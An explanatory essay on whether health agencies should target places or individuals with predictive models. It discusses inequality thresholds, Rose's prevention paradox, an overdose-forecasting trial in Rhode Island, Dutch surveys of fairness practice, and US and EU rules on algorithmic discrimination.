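A health agency with limited money can offer help to everyone in certain places, or use a model to find individuals wherever they live. Suppose two neighbourhoods have 1,000 residents each, and 30% of residents in the poorer one are at high risk of a heart attack, compared with 10% in the other. A prevention programme can take 100 people.

Offering 100 places at random across both neighbourhoods would reach 20 high-risk people. Offering them all at random in the poorer neighbourhood would reach 30. A model with 50% precision would reach 50, but the data, software and staff to run it cost money. If they took 40% of the budget, only 60 places would be left and the model would reach 30, the same number as random offers in the poorer neighbourhood. The next table repeats the calculation for neighbourhoods that are more alike or more different, with the same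 average risk.

| High-risk share in each neighbourhood | Reached at random | Reached in the poorer neighbourhood | Reached by a free model | Model is worthwhile if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% and 18% | 20 | 22 | 50 | 56% of the budget |
| 30% and 10% | 20 | 30 | 50 | 40% of the budget |
| 39% and 1% | 20 | 39 | 50 | 22% of the budget |

The more unequal neighbourhoods are, the less an agency gains from predicting who is at risk within them. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*. In their model, an agency can either pay for predictions and help the individuals who are worst off, or help the places with the worst averages and let local staff choose whom to help there. They find that individual prediction does better only when inequality between places is low and the budget is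 large.

In one simple case, the share of residents who are too well off to benefit fully varies evenly from place to place. The place-based method is sure to do at least as well when:

cost of prediction / budget ≥ r × (1 − g × (1 − b))

Here r is the average share of well-off residents, g is how widely that share varies between places (from 0 to 1), and b is the share of the population that the budget could help. Suppose half of all residents are well off, the share ranges from 10% to 90% across places (so g is 0.8), and the budget covers a tenth of the population. The formula then gives 14%, which is the average share of well-off residents in the poorest tenth of places. Helping everyone in those places therefore wastes at most 14% of the money. A model that costs more than 14% of the budget wastes more than that, even if its predictions are perfect.

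If places range only from 40% to 60%, the threshold rises to 41%. If they range from 10% to 90% but the budget covers half the population, the threshold is 30%, because the agency has to extend help to places where more people are well off.

Shirali and colleagues also compared the methods on American school districts, with household income as the measure of need and predictions costing 20% of the budget. Choosing districts worked better around Los Angeles and in New York, while choosing individuals worked better in Utah, where the districts were much more alike.

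These comparisons favour targeting places in two ways. The researchers assumed that local staff could leave out the best-off 30% of students in each district almost without error, a form of individual targeting that costs nothing. They also assumed that individual predictions would use 20% of the budget, which may be far too much for a health system that already has patients' records and software to analyse them. The theory allows for cheap predictions and for local staff who help everybody, but its case for targeting places is weaker under those conditions.

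Area scores are also only weakly correlated with residents' own circumstances, so most American neighbourhoods probably resemble the earlier rows of the table more than the last one.

Averages for places have the practical advantage of being easier to estimate. Errors about individuals partly cancel out in an average, so an agency can identify the worst-off district from far fewer records than it would need to rank every resident. Privacy rules can also limit the data available about individuals, and *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) extends the same theory to how these limits affect the choice.

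Waiting for better predictions also delays help. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) finds that when inequality is high, it can be better to help people at once than to collect more information first. When a few people are in much greater need than everyone else, they are easier to identify early and lose more by waiting.

Even accurate predictions may achieve little. Shirali and colleagues cite research in which early-warning systems for school dropout identified the right students but hardly improved results.

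Besides efficiency, it matters who each approach leaves out. In the first example, targeting the poorer neighbourhood leaves out all 100 high-risk people in the richer one. Using the model could reach some of them, but if its label understates the needs of poor people, it could leave out many residents of the poorer neighbourhood instead. As a compromise, an agency could advertise the programme in the poorer neighbourhood and accept anyone elsewhere who meets a simple test of need.

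### Lowering everyone's risk

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued in 1985 that looking for high-risk people, whether by address or by individual score, can miss most of the disease, because many people at small risk may produce more cases than a few at high risk. He also distinguished the causes of individual cases from the causes of a population's rate of disease. If everyone in a city breathes the same dirty air, comparing its residents will show why some are more susceptible than others, but not that the air is making the whole city ill.

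Suppose 100 people in a city of 1,000 have a 20% risk of heart disease and the other 900 have a 4% risk. The first group will have 20 cases and the second 36. A programme that halves the risk in the first group prevents 10 cases. A measure that cuts everyone's risk by a quarter, such as cleaner air or less salt in food, prevents 14.

Such a measure does little for most of the people it affects, a drawback Rose called the prevention paradox. Each low-risk person's chance of illness falls from 4% to 3%, so 99 in 100 of them gain nothing. That is a good reason not to give them all a drug with side effects, but a weak reason not to clean the air.

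Measures that cover a whole population don't always narrow health gaps. An advertising campaign about diet may do the most for people with the money and time to follow its advice. A limit on vehicle exhaust needs no effort from residents, and people who live beside a motorway will usually benefit most. A neighbourhood score is useful for deciding where to start such measures without ranking the residents.

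### Overdose forecasts in Rhode Island

PROVIDENT, a project in Rhode Island, tested neighbourhood prediction in a randomised trial. Its researchers trained a machine-learning model on data from 2016 to 2020 to forecast fatal overdoses in each neighbourhood over the next six months. Before the trial, they agreed with the state health department that the model had to pick out 20% of neighbourhoods that would contain at least 40% of overdose deaths, including at least one neighbourhood in every town.

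The neighbourhoods the model picked had 40.2% of deaths, which met the target. They averaged about 2.7 times as many deaths as the other neighbourhoods. But about 60% of deaths happened elsewhere, which again illustrates Rose's point. Sending every outreach worker to the priority neighbourhoods would have missed most of the people who later died.

The trial ran from November 2021 to August 2024. The health department received forecasts for half of the state's 39 cities and towns, so researchers could compare overdoses in places with and without forecasts. This design is much stronger than checking forecasts against past records, because it tests whether using the forecasts prevents overdoses. It is harder to tell whether any such model helps more than a simple map of recent deaths, which outreach workers may already know well.

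With only 39 cities and towns, the trial could easily miss a modest benefit. A disappointing result could also mean that the forecasts were wrong, that local organisations didn't use them, or that the services didn't prevent deaths even in the right places. In *Assessing User Engagement With an Interactive Mapping Dashboard for Overdose Prevention*, Skinner, Neill and colleagues studied the second possibility by examining how organisations used the online map that displayed the forecasts.

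The team posted its results in April 2026 and discussed them at a webinar that month. NDARC's announcement, *Neighbourhood-level forecasting to predict and prevent overdose deaths* (2026), describes the design but gives no figure for the effect on overdoses.

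## Do public-health modellers assess fairness in practice, and must they?

Public-health modellers seldom assess fairness formally, and the law seldom requires them to. The most detailed evidence comes from the Netherlands, where one research group examined modellers' publications and then surveyed researchers about their practices. American and European rules mostly concern decisions about individuals, so they leave out many systems that rank places or forecast disease.

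### What 35 papers reported

Altamirano, Vreeken and Ghebreab (2025), in *Machine Learning and Public Health*, reviewed 35 studies published between January 2021 and February 2025. Each study trained a machine-learning model on a public-health question, and either used Dutch data or had an author at a Dutch institution. The reviewers had planned to cover the work of Amsterdam's municipal health service, but they found no eligible papers in its archive and widened the search to the whole country.

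Two reviewers scored each study on ten questions, from 0 (topic not mentioned) to 3 (topic discussed extensively). A study could score 1 for data bias with a single sentence saying that some data were missing. The table shows seven of the ten questions.

| Topic | Average score (0 to 3) | Studies that did not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling and missing data | 1.64 | 3 |
| Bias in the data | 0.74 | 6 |
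| Bias in the model | 0.54 | 13 |
| Groups at risk of harm | 0.37 | 20 |
| Steps to reduce unfair harm | 0.13 | 28 |
| Sensitive attributes | 0.07 | 30 |
| Fairness in machine learning | 0.06 | 31 |

Most studies described their sampling well, which is a long-standing expectation in epidemiology. None used a fairness metric or compared its model's errors between groups, although many had collected enough social and demographic data to make some comparisons.

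Some of the 35 studies cannot be faulted for not mentioning fairness. The set includes models of nitrate leaching from farm soil, mould toxins in animal feed, food safety in dairies, air quality during lockdown and the flavours of e-cigarette liquids. For most of these, it is hard to say what equal error rates between groups of people would mean. Even if all five are among the 31 studies that did not mention fairness, 26 of the remaining 30 did not mention it either.

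The scores measure what researchers wrote, so a low score does not show that a model was unfair. The search was also limited, because the final selection came from only the first 100 abstracts for each period, out of 1,270 Google Scholar results for the first and 670 for the second. A fuller search would probably change the averages, but it would reverse the result only if it found a very different set of papers.

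### What 73 researchers said they do

Researchers may check a model for fairness without reporting it in their paper. To learn what researchers do in practice, Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab interviewed four experts and then surveyed 73 researchers in the Netherlands between February and August 2025 (*From Awareness to Action*, 2026). About a third worked mainly in data science or machine learning, and most of the others in public health or epidemiology.

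| What researchers reported | Number out of 73 |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis of underrepresented groups | 49 |
| Informal discussion of bias | 38 |
| Fairness metrics or similar statistical methods | 10 |
| Review by outside experts | 8 |
| Little or no evaluation and mitigation of bias in a specific project | 53 |
| Little or no fairness monitoring in a specific project | 59 |

Only 14% of survey respondents used fairness metrics, while nearly three-quarters did little or no mitigation and 81% did little or no monitoring. Two-thirds reported doing sensitivity analyses of underrepresented groups, but the review found no paper that compared errors between groups. Researchers may make these checks without publishing them, or they may overstate what they do. The two studies can't show which explanation is right because they did not match survey answers to papers.

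The monitoring figure probably makes practice look worse than it is. Only two of the 35 models in the review were in use in a clinic or public-health system, and the others didn't need monitoring. The question also combined monitoring with training stakeholders about bias, so a team that did only one of these might have chosen a low answer.

The survey's most hopeful result concerns an imaginary lifestyle app that gives people in poorer neighbourhoods fewer recommendations. The researchers asked respondents whether they would sacrifice accuracy to make access equal, and 62% accepted a small loss and 22% a moderate one. The researchers emphasise the combined 84%, but another 6% would have accepted a significant loss. However, the question did not define "small", and respondents had nothing to lose by giving up accuracy in an imaginary app, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would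 accept in their own models.

The paper also states that 26% of respondents "implemented corrective actions", but that figure comes from the same imaginary case. Eight people said they would correct the app immediately, and another 11 said they would suggest corrections.

All the survey answers are self-reported. The researchers had no sampling frame (a complete list of the people they wanted to study). They sent 105 personal invitations and also advertised on social media and at events, so the response rate is unknown. They rightly present the percentages as patterns in this group, not as estimates for the country. If people interested in fairness were more likely to answer, practice outside this group may be worse.

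### Why don't they do more?

Altamirano and colleagues interpret the survey using three theories of why people and organisations fail to act on what they know. They conclude that individuals rather than institutions hold knowledge about fairness, that training is scarce, and that incentives favour accuracy and output.

The evidence is strongest for the lack of training. Thirty-seven respondents said their group or organisation had no training programme on fairness, and nobody named internal training as a way to keep up with the subject. But the survey doesn't show that training would change what people do, because the sample was too small to test whether groups with training did more about fairness.

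The explanation about incentives has much less support. The survey had no questions about promotion, funding or what journals reward. Its one question about trading accuracy for fairness is some evidence against it, since nine in ten respondents said they would give up at least some accuracy.

Teams may also skip fairness checks because they have difficulty getting data. Fifty-two respondents had trouble sharing data or making systems work together, 50 had limited access to good data and 30 faced legal barriers. Researchers who can't obtain patients' ethnicity can't compare errors by ethnicity, though they may still be able to compare them by the deprivation of patients' postcodes. But these answers concern obstacles to using machine learning in general. Respondents weren't asked why a team had skipped a fairness check, so all the explanations remain inferences.

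### What the 2025 guidelines ask for

Until recently, modellers also had little guidance written for public health. *Machine Learning Applications in Population and Public Health* (2025) presents guidelines from a panel of 17 experts in fields including computer science, epidemiology, ethics and sociology. The panel developed them through workshops and two rounds of written feedback. Its literature reviews suggest that the Dutch results are not unusual. In one review of 20 studies on risk factors for chronic disease, nine studies mentioned algorithmic bias, mostly superficially.

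The guidelines contain five recommendations arranged by theme. The table rearranges their main requests by stage of work.

| Stage | What the guidelines ask modellers to do |
|---|---|
| Planning | Work with disadvantaged communities, including on the choice of label and inputs; judge risk by the harm a model could do, not by its complexity |
| Collecting data | Use representative, current data and standard collection methods; protect privacy when using data without consent in an emergency |
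| Building and testing | Compare performance and error rates across groups; do more to reduce bias where the possible harm is greater |
| Publishing | Describe the data, methods and steps taken against bias, with a plain-language summary |
| Using the model | Keep checking performance across groups, audit the model after major updates and ask affected communities for feedback |

Judging risk by possible harm is sensible because a simple formula that allocates hospital beds can hurt more people than a complex model that nobody uses. Because poorer countries may not be able to afford every check, the guidelines suggest that they begin with the uses where disparities are greatest.

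The guidelines do not require developers to include social determinants in a model or to audit the model by them. They recommend collecting good data on employment, education and other socioeconomic factors, and include adjusting for socioeconomic variables as one practical way to reduce bias. They also advise against using health spending as a measure of need. But a team could compare error rates only by age and sex, publish the results and reasonably claim to have followed the advice on testing. It might then miss the gaps between deprived and prosperous areas that worry population-health researchers most.

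The guidelines are voluntary, and the panel still wants health agencies to pilot them. It suggests enforcing them through independent review panels or a certification scheme. It also says they support an American executive order on safe and trustworthy AI, which President Trump had revoked in January 2025.

### The American rule on patient care tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation from the Department of Health and Human Services applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", meaning tools that support clinical decisions. The definition includes paper flowcharts as well as software.

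Since May 2025, hospitals and other organisations covered by the regulation have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

Most clinical risk models use age or sex, so removing race from a model does not usually take it outside the rule. The care-management algorithm that predicted spending instead of illness did not use race but used age and sex, so a hospital using it today would have to consider the risk of discrimination. But the regulation doesn't specify a fairness test or require anyone to check the label, and hospitals can decide much of what counts as "reasonable efforts".

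Income and neighbourhood are not among the characteristics that trigger the duty. Using the Social Deprivation Index as an input would not by itself trigger it, because that index excludes race. Using the Social Vulnerability Index might, because it counts minority residents, although it describes an area rather than the patient.

### Effects without intentions

Since late 2025, federal agencies have narrowed a related protection. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money. Agencies' regulations had long applied it to disparate impact, meaning practices that unintentionally harm one group more than another.

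The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December 2025. It argued in its notice in the Federal Register (2025) that the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination and that the wider regulations raised serious legal and constitutional concerns. HHS (2026) announced a similar change on 23 July 2026. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, HHS issued the rule without inviting public comment and put it into effect immediately.

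This change matters for algorithms because the harm they cause is often unintentional. Suppose a hospital uses a score to decide who gets extra care, and because the score predicts spending, the hospital offers that care to 20% of its sickest white patients but only 10% of equally sick Black patients. Under the old regulations, HHS could have asked the hospital to justify the gap. Now HHS would need evidence that somebody meant to disadvantage Black patients, which is hard to find when the developers chose spending because it was a convenient label.

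The July rule changed the Title VI regulations but did not repeal the duties under section 1557, which has its own regulation. The practical effect of those duties is less certain, because section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI. If HHS decides that discrimination under section 1557 must also be intentional, a hospital will face little legal risk under it from a tool that harms patients unintentionally.

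HHS has also eased the certification requirements for health software. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that the final rule, published in October 2026, fell well short of the overhaul HHS proposed the previous December. The department expects the rule to save $1.5 billion in compliance costs. Certification can require software companies to disclose how their predictive tools work, so a hospital should check which disclosures it can still expect.

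Hospitals can also ask suppliers for more than the law requires. Runquist offers them sample contract clauses, a checklist for auditing a tool before buying it, and criteria for deciding when to keep race as an input. A large hospital system can probably get a supplier to accept such terms, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power. Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small systems and those that serve many poor patients.

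### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. In health, these include systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for healthcare, systems that set prices for individuals' health insurance, and systems that prioritise emergency patients. AI in medical devices can also be high-risk if the device needs an outside safety assessment.

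Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. The data must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system, which gives developers some reason to consider local social conditions. Like the American regulation, the Act leaves the choice of fairness test open.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as deciding who qualifies for care, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

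The Act also exempts AI developed solely for scientific research, which would cover many models like those in the Dutch review. Altamirano and colleagues point out that neither Dutch nor European rules require public-health researchers to report algorithmic bias. The Netherlands has a public register of algorithms that government bodies use, including some for disease surveillance. Residents can use the register to find out that a system exists, but they need test results to know whether it is fair.

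### Systems that decide nothing about a named patient

The next table applies the wording of the American and European rules to the kinds of system described in earlier sections, as if each system were used in both places. Regulators or courts could interpret the borderline cases differently.

| System | Section 1557 duties on tools | EU high-risk duties, once they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Score that selects patients for extra care | Yes | Yes, if a public authority uses it to decide who qualifies |
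| Heart-risk calculator with a deprivation index | Yes | Only if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment |
| Model that selects children's homes for lead inspections | Probably not | Unclear |
| Forecast of overdoses by neighbourhood | Probably not | Probably not |
| Formula for paying health plans | Probably not | Probably not |
| Pollution score that directs public money | No | No |

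The lead-poisoning model is the hardest to classify because it scores individual children but results in a visit from a housing inspector rather than a clinical decision. A neighbourhood score can also become regulated when its use changes. The section 1557 duties on tools probably do not apply when a health department uses a deprivation index to choose a site for a clinic, but they do apply when a hospital adds the same index to a patient's risk score.

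Systems outside these rules can still do serious harm. In the North Carolina simulation, places with older, non-white voters lost over a third of their share of supplies, even though nobody would have made decisions about individual patients.

Title VI is broader than the rules on patient tools because it covers any programme that receives federal money, including many run by state and city health departments. Its disparate-impact regulations suited area scores particularly well, since such a score can disadvantage one racial group even if it doesn't use race and nobody intends the harm. But individuals have been unable to sue under those regulations since the Supreme Court decided *Alexander v. Sandoval* in 2001, so enforcement has depended on federal agencies. Now that HHS has dropped disparate impact, someone who objects to the racial effects of a health department's area score has lost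 the most direct route to a federal remedy.

A public agency can still set its own conditions for accepting a model, as Rhode Island's health department did for the overdose forecasts. It could, for example, refuse to use a forecast that misses a larger share of cases in deprived neighbourhoods than elsewhere.
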